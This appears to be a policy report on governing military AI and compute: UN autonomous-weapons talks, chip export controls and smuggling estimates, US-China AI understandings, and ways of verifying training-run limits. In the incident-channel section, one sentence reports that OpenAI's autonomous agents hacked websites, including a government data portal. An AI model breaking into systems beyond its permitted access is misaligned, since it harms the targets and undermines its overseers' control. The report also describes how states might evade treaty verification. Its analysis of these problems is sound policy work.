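The total in favour hardly changed as the requests became more ambitious, but some of the countries voting against did. In 2023, the United Nations listed Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents. By 2026 they were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in both years.

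The resolution that received 163 votes called for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying that it had to be binding, though campaigners often cite the vote as support for a treaty. Closer to 100 states wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the conference.

The conference opened on 16 November and stopped before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate, so members could not adopt an agenda. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, campaigners thought Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* had reported before the conference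 that Russia wanted to stop the EU from denouncing the war there. Either motive would have given Russia a reason to delay talks on any subject.

Much of the week's work then took place in private. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, over the exclusion of states that had not joined the convention. Delegates finished before dawn on Saturday 21 November, after arguing for hours over a few words. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Under the final text, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

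The experts will work through 2027 and 2028, and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument is "still open". It is, but any one member can still block it in 2028. The experts now have a definite document to write, whereas in 2021 they were to elaborate "possible measures". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse", according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

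Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed binding rules. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but credited the American delegates with looking for wording that everyone could accept. The American delegation also mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. Because the talks operated by consensus, Russia's objections protected American freedom of action as well as its own, and Russia took most of the blame.

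China's position is harder to establish. It abstained in October, but in Geneva it was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this calculated ambiguity, since China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions have matured. As long as Russia and the United States say no, China can appear cooperative without having to accept binding limits.

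### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Governments that did not want a treaty could instead endorse declarations with no legal force. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will test their systems, have senior officials oversee the riskiest ones and be able to switch off any that do not work as intended. Nearly 60 states, mostly American allies and partners, had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

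The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) aimed for wider support. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call for responsible use. About 60 states backed a more detailed document in Seoul the next year, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Russia has endorsed none of these documents.

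A leader without scruples risks little by signing such a text, since it has no inspectors or penalties and nobody loses a benefit by ignoring it. The United States and China still declined to sign in A Coruña. They may have thought that even a voluntary text would give critics something to quote against them, or the Trump administration may have disliked international declarations on AI. In November 2025 it had also voted, with Russia, against two UN resolutions on military AI. One concerned the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems and passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

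Declarations can still help governments that already mean to be careful, by giving their armed forces a common standard for testing.

### Why autonomy is hard to check

Two drones can be physically identical even though only one needs a person's approval to attack, because the difference may be a single software setting. Inspectors could count the drones and measure their range without learning which was which. Even if they examined and approved the software, the owner could install a different version after they left.

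It's also hard to prove a breach after an attack. Sarin leaves chemical traces in soil and blood, which is how inspectors established that Syria had used it. The wreckage of a drone strike does not usually show whether someone approved the target. Anews notes that public information often does not make clear how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

The government that launched the drone may have a record of who approved what. The Lieber Institute suggests that a treaty should require such logs, along with fail-safes and a duty to share information after civilians come to harm. Logs would help honest governments investigate mistakes, but a dishonest one could alter them unless the system sealed each entry as it was made and outsiders held a copy of the seal. Even then, the outsiders would have to know that the army had not used other drones that kept no log.

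Armies would also have good reason to refuse access to a weapon's targeting software, because someone who can read it can learn how to fool the weapon, perhaps by disguising a vehicle or jamming the right sensor. This is a severe case of Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off.

Their model also assumes that a rival notices at once when secret arming succeeds. But a government that quietly removed the human approval step from its drones might go undetected until the next war, and it would keep the benefits of the treaty in the meantime.

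The rule is also hard to define. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran in 2026, according to Antena 3. One person approving them all would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Many people shared the work, but a treaty that only required human approval would not guarantee them any minimum time to consider each target.

On the same day, an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, where Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite a journalistic investigation that traced the probable cause to outdated information in Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system. People were still formally in charge, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike.

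Captured weapons are the most promising source of evidence. Engineers who recover an enemy drone intact can sometimes find out whether its software can recognise people and attack them without a radio link. That would show that the drone had a forbidden capability, though not necessarily that it had been used. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control. Examining captured drones would help to police the first ban, but would provide much less evidence about violations of the second.

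### A treaty among the willing

Wan and colleagues argue that states should stop waiting for consensus and repeat the Oslo Process for autonomous weapons. They concede that the largest military powers would not join at first, but expect standards to spread once some states have adopted them. Campaigners have suggested negotiating through the UN General Assembly, where the majority decides.

The CCW also has its own little-used route to negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that any member can propose a new protocol in writing, and that the UN Secretary-General must call a negotiating conference if a majority of members (65 of 128) agree. By September 2026, 70 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, so supporters may already have the majority they need. Opponents could still block a protocol at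 the conference, because the convention requires members to adopt new protocols the same way as the convention itself, which governments agreed by consensus.

One objection to a treaty outside the CCW is that it would bind only governments that did not intend to use the weapons anyway. Russia, the United States and Israel would stay out. Russia's delegate has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and Britain regards the CCW as uniquely suited to the subject. Both may be sincere, but they could also know that a single state can veto an agreement there.

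The landmine and cluster munition treaties answer part of this objection. They led to the destruction of huge stocks and made the weapons harder to sell, even for a company in the United States, which had never signed. Both effects depended on the weapons being physical goods that members could count, burn and stop at a port. Under a treaty on autonomous weapons, there would be less to destroy, because an army could keep its drones and promise to change their software. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, said in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. That makes a rule more desirable but also makes the supply harder to cut off.

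The effect of a weapons treaty depends heavily on which producers join. Britain, France, Germany and Italy had all produced landmines before they signed the Ottawa Convention, so their signatures removed real suppliers. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons. If those producers stayed out, a treaty would cover few of the weapons that matter. European positions are not entirely clear, however. The same report describes European and NATO states as supporting a protocol or being open to one, and France joined 50 countries in October in calling human control over force urgent.

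States on Russia's border would also be a problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons. They left the Ottawa Convention over anti-personnel mines, which many soldiers consider old-fashioned, and autonomous drones would be much more useful to them. In Geneva, Ukraine was among the states that said they supported a protocol or were open to one. But it had also joined the Ottawa Convention, so its signature on a new treaty would be weak evidence of what its army would do in a war.

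## Export controls on AI chips

An export control can restrain a state without its agreement, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit China's compute, the processing power that companies and armies need to train and run AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the rules, says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage.

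### Who can refuse to sell

An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed them data. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the memory. To make its most advanced dies, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

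A buyer that these few firms refuse cannot get the best chips elsewhere. According to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the best mass-production process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch does not expect China to build its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

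Most of these companies are not American, but nearly all of them rely on American software or equipment. The United States claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on its technology, and uses it to forbid Taiwanese factories from shipping certain chips to Chinese customers. It still needs help from its allies. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own limits on chipmaking equipment in 2023, and the United States widened its list that October, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

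### Thresholds and redesigned chips

The October 2022 rules required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for how fast the chip exchanged data with other chips. The speed measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, above the threshold of 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) notes that the 2022 rules also covered computers containing such chips.

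Nvidia responded with the H800, which was still legal to export because it exchanged data more slowly than the H100, though it calculated about as fast. In October 2023, the bureau dropped the data-exchange test, so the controls now covered the H800. It also limited processing performance relative to a chip's area, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many small chips. It extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries to discourage resale. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip with fast memory.

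In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and claimed authority over more foreign-made goods, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. Chinese companies had anticipated this and stockpiled foreign memory. Epoch estimates their stockpile at more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

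The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have applied worldwide. It favoured 18 close partners, limited how much compute many other countries could import, and controlled advanced AI models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Days before the 15 May compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

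### The H20 and H200

In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. The administration relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a far more powerful chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, an independent U.S. laboratory had to test the chips, and the U.S. government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. By May, the U.S. government had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese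 companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

Beijing then held up the deliveries. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and reportedly worried that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities because they had passed through American territory. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

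### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had once advised that its rules did not cover such services, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

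Under a rule released on 16 November 2026, companies need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. Operators already providing that much access have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule also covers chips sold years ago. It also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. But The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exemption for systems that recommend products and posts.

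The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had asked Congress for a law giving it this power, apparently because it thought it did not already have it. The bureau now says its 2023 rules already banned such rentals. Its announcement attributes the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was divided. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not name any.

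### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent in peak speed to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the diverted chips alleged in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted for false or exaggerated claims and assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, which gave 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, and gave 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about unobserved trade. The detection rate is the weakest part, because Epoch based it partly on tax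 evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates differ widely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. SemiAnalysis, which tracks chip production and destinations, estimates that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts that into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model, but SemiAnalysis has not published the details needed to check this. Nvidia says recent court cases show diversion of less than 0.5% of controlled products, but that figure excludes any diversion that never reached court.

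Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons.

The court cases involve smaller sums. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026) reports that a middleman bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that prosecutors allege at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Press reports often confuse the two figures. Prosecutors also say the defendants used replica servers to deceive inspectors. In October, American authorities arrested a company owner in a case involving another $300 million of servers.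 Taiwan has accused nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers, 74 of which reached China. Most of these cases have not gone to trial.

Some breaches were visible before anyone was charged. American officials told Bloomberg that the middleman in the Supermicro case lacked the data centre space to house what it bought, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia answered that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is no cause for alarm, and has said it is working on a tool that could locate its chips. For now, enforcement depends heavily on sellers questioning profitable customers.

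The penalties for breaking export controls fall on middlemen. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and the Chinese government loses nothing when a smuggler goes to prison abroad. Iklé's question about what follows detection therefore has a different answer than it would under a treaty. The United States needs enough traders in Singapore or Taipei to fear the consequences of a breach, but it does not need Xi Jinping to fear them.

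Even strict enforcement might not stop a small military project. The research group C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had acquired at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is too few to be useful to a leading AI company, but a laboratory adapting an existing model to recognise targets might not need many more.

### China's own chips and its share of world compute

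Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Since Huawei's chips are also much weaker, their total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's strongest chip calculates about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Epoch based this estimate on the memory Huawei could obtain. About 750,000 of the chips use a slower kind of memory that China makes in quantity. Another 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had only this last source, its output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The December 2024 control on memory therefore seems to limit China more than officials could have shown at the time, when Huawei was still using its stockpile.

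Chinese companies may obtain as much compute by renting as by smuggling, or far more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates how much of American cloud companies' capacity could be left for Chinese customers after American AI companies have taken their share. The estimate runs from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, a range so wide that it mainly reflects how little is known.

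| | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | Chip sales and memory supply (Epoch AI) |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Memory supply (Epoch AI) |
| Smuggled into China by end of 2025 | 660,000 | Known cases and dealer counts (Epoch AI) |
| Rented abroad by Chinese companies | 670,000 to 9 million | Spare capacity in American clouds |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent calculations of China's total AI compute. One analyst counted shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access, and reached 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work, and reached 2.8 million, but admits that this method involved a good deal of guesswork. Epoch finds from customs records and Chinese production data that about 10% of the AI compute made since 2022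 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

### How far Chinese models trail

China's models lag much less than its share of compute would suggest. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability and measures how long Chinese developers take to match each American advance. Since 2023 they have taken seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind.

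Britain's AI Security Institute found a narrower and shrinking gap. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute judged the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to be four to seven months behind leading closed models in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, while an independent index cited in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* shows it staying about the same. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as the United States closes off rented chips and stops Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models.

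Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index puts the gap between American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. This is a difference in leaderboard scores, so it does not contradict a lag of several months. Leaderboards can also miss abilities that matter to an army. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, topped a popular coding leaderboard in July 2026. In a later test, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Still, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

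China can stay this close because it can concentrate its chips on a few projects. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a shortage of chips mainly limits how many companies can compete, how many models they can train at once and how many people can use them. RAND also expects the controls to constrain China more as training requires more chips, since matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

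The controls cannot explain the whole gap between American and Chinese developers. American companies also have more money and staff, and the average lag of seven months includes 2023, when many Chinese developers still had chips they had bought legally. Shortages of memory and lithography equipment are stronger evidence of the controls' effect because they match specific bans.

### What CoCom did to the Soviet bloc

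The United States and its allies ran a similar system against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, grew to 17 governments, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They kept common lists of military and dual-use goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

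CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from matching the United States in nuclear missiles, which the Soviets could build with their own industry. Its export controls did more damage in computing, where Soviet engineers spent years copying IBM machines and remained behind the United States. The controls were only one cause, since central planning also held the industry back.

The best-known failure of CoCom, the Western export control body during the Cold War, came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. When the sale became public in 1987, American politicians blamed it for making Soviet submarines harder to hear, although the Soviet navy had begun making them quieter before the sale.

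Supply is more concentrated today than during the Cold War. The most advanced chips depend on a single company, ASML, and no Soviet purchase depended on one company in this way. But Western companies sold little to the Soviet bloc, whereas Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia's shareholders therefore had much more to lose, and China can retaliate by withholding goods that the West needs.

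### Whether denial is worth its costs

Supporters of export controls argue that even if a government will use AI for conquest whatever it signs, and its incentives cannot be changed, it still cannot train a model on chips it does not have. Dodge and Hochberg, who would rely on industrial chokepoints instead of AI treaties, concede that the chokepoints still have to be enforced. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave its output below half of Nvidia's. The think tank IFP opposed selling China the B30A, a proposed chip over 12 times as powerful as the H20, because Chinese laboratories could then build supercomputers equal to American ones at a similar cost.

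Critics reply that export controls push China to do without American suppliers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI compute, after the United States restricted the H20. Chinese developers who must use Huawei's chips also find faults in its software, which helps Huawei fix them. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials reportedly hoped that selling the H200 would slow this process. Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in suggests that it wanted independence whether or not Washington sold them. The controls probably speed up Chinese chipmaking, but it is not clear that lifting them now would slow it.

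The H200 decision better supports a different criticism, that export controls can be undone from within the United States. The controls don't need China's consent, but Nvidia can lobby against them and a president can trade them for something else. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Trump announced on social media that the H200 could be sold to China, and the government took a quarter of the chips' value in tariffs. The United States had treated the chip as too dangerous to sell to China in November, and China's intentions had not changed since then.

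Selling was tempting partly because refusing was expensive, but how expensive depends on demand. The bank Jefferies forecast that the rental rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If demand fell, sellers would lose more by refusing, and Washington would face more pressure to allow sales.

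Controls can also weaken the motive to negotiate. Iran accepted nuclear limits when the United States offered to lift sanctions, so restrictions can lead a government to negotiate if it can get them lifted. But Washington cannot offer to lift chip controls if it thinks Chinese leaders will misuse advanced chips under any agreement. Trying to withhold the chips permanently undermines using them in negotiations, and vice versa.

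The controls also do not restrain the state that imposes them. They widen the lead of a country that already has 72% of the compute, and they do not limit how its own army or police may use it. A president without scruples would therefore have good reason to support them.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a larger lead could make American restraint easier, because it would give democracies "breathing room" to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that the United States would ever feel far enough ahead to do so. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people call for tighter export controls so that the country would have room to slow down. When Qian asked how far ahead it would need to be, nobody had a clear answer.

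## A verified AI agreement between the United States and China

If the United States and China agreed to slow down together, the size of the American lead would matter less, but each government would need to know what the other was training. So far they have agreed only to talk, to warn each other about accidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

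### The incident channel

Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Xi then said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control.

The two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ little except in what they call the technology. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese text uses "AI". This difference is trivial, but it is a reason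 not to rely on one government's account of what both agreed to.

Even leaders without scruples have a reason to want the channel. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents broke into a Chinese power grid by mistake, Beijing might take it for an attack and retaliate, which would hurt both countries. But a government that attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. The channel will help most if the caller can support its explanation with evidence, such as the agents' logs, but neither announcement requires the caller to provide any. The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will be on each end of the line.

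Two trade negotiators, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent, lead the dialogue. They held the first session during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The next session was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News*. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December, though the session may well have taken place.

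### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the rule from that interview. The broad one covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrow one is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

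China's account is vaguer. According to Rediff (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This proposal does not mention armed forces. China's foreign ministry also described no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

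Neither leader would give anything up by accepting the narrow version, since both have every reason to keep the decision to start a war for themselves. It would still allow a general to order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets, because a human would have launched the operation. The United States could therefore accept this rule in Shenzhen while opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva the same week.

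The broad version would restrain both armies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported a narrower statement from November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. That statement also had no inspectors to verify it, but it covered only one decision, and few leaders would want a machine to fire nuclear weapons without their approval.

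On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The Trump-Xi understandings have no independent checks, and the G20 has no power to impose any. Less than two weeks before Burnham's proposal, Trump had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

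### A rule that inspectors could check

Daley examines a more demanding agreement. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on listed chips. Any such run that a government had not declared and opened to monitoring would be a breach. Each country would know when the other had started a large run, and neither would have to stop training.

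A selfish leader could want such an agreement because a government that knows nothing about its rival's projects has to prepare for the worst, and may start a costly emergency programme in response to a rumour. If both sides expect to keep developing AI, and neither thinks a few months' lead will last, each may gain more from being warned about the other's projects than it loses by disclosing its own.

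In Daley's scheme, national laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A technical office run by both governments would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access when the two did not match. The governments would agree in advance which breaches mattered and what the consequences would be, such as tighter inspection or the loss of access to the other's markets. Countries that host chips for foreign customers, such as Malaysia, would also have to cooperate.

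The office would also have to detect training runs quickly. Daley notes that if it discovers a run after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery is informative but too late to serve as a warning.

### Chips, power, traffic and workload

For a rough estimate of how much a cheater would have to hide, suppose the threshold is 10²⁷ operations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and might achieve 40% of that in practice. Finishing a run of that size in 100 days would take about 290,000 of these chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 400 megawatts, roughly what 300,000 American homes use.

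Monitors could look for such a run in four ways.

| What to observe | Method | Readiness | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, counts at data centres | Possible now, but records have large gaps | How much compute a country could mobilise, and where it is |
| Power | Satellites, electricity records, sensors on site | Satellites work now; sensors need more testing | When a project speeds up, and how often sites fail |
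| Data traffic | Sealed devices on the cables between chips | Nobody has tested a full system against a state | How a developer organises its cluster |
| Workload | Records made by the chips, with repeat calculations | The parts exist, but states could attack them | The model, its data and its training methods, if protection fails |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that need no help from the inspected country, such as satellite imagery, from those that need access or special hardware. Satellite images can reveal a 400-megawatt site by its substations and cooling equipment, but not whether its chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. A government could also divide a training run among ten 40-megawatt sites, though training would be somewhat slower and less efficient.

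Chip inventories are already incomplete because of smuggling. The smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates are in China would be enough for two runs of this size at once, if somebody could gather them, and few of their owners would want to declare them. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories, because Huawei's chips do not pass through Taiwan.

Data traffic can reveal whether chips are training a model or serving customers. Chips that train one model together must exchange results continually, while chips that serve customers can work in much smaller groups. A device on the cables between groups could detect whether they were exchanging too much data to be working separately. The inspected government would worry that the device was also copying the data, and the inspecting government would worry that its rival had tampered with the device.

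*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check the workload itself. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are working on, and the developer would keep a record of each training run. An inspector could later take a few chips, read the fingerprints and repeat part of the declared calculation to see whether it produced the same result. Fingerprints from a hidden run would not match any of the records.

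The inspector would need to examine only a small number of chips. If a country had declared 2.7 million H100-equivalents and used 290,000 of them in a hidden run, a random sample of 27 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. This assumes that the inventory is complete and that nobody can alter the fingerprints. Both conditions are much harder to achieve than the sampling.

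Researchers have already broken similar protections. In the *TEE.fail* attack (2025), a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors designed to protect data even from a computer's owner. A government has far more money and controls the building where the chips are kept, so chip reports that are reliable for a commercial customer might not be reliable under a treaty.

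In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore propose combining six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but caution that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

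Combining detection methods helps a great deal when a cheater has to defeat each one separately. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of exposing a training run would together have about an 88% chance. But if a government built an entire data centre in secret, the devices attached to declared chips would not detect it. Detection would then depend on satellites, spies, purchase records and informants, and informants take greater risks in China than in the United States.

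### Why a compute threshold ages

The same calculation would give a different result a few years later, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that rate continued, a government could match the original run's capability with far fewer chips.

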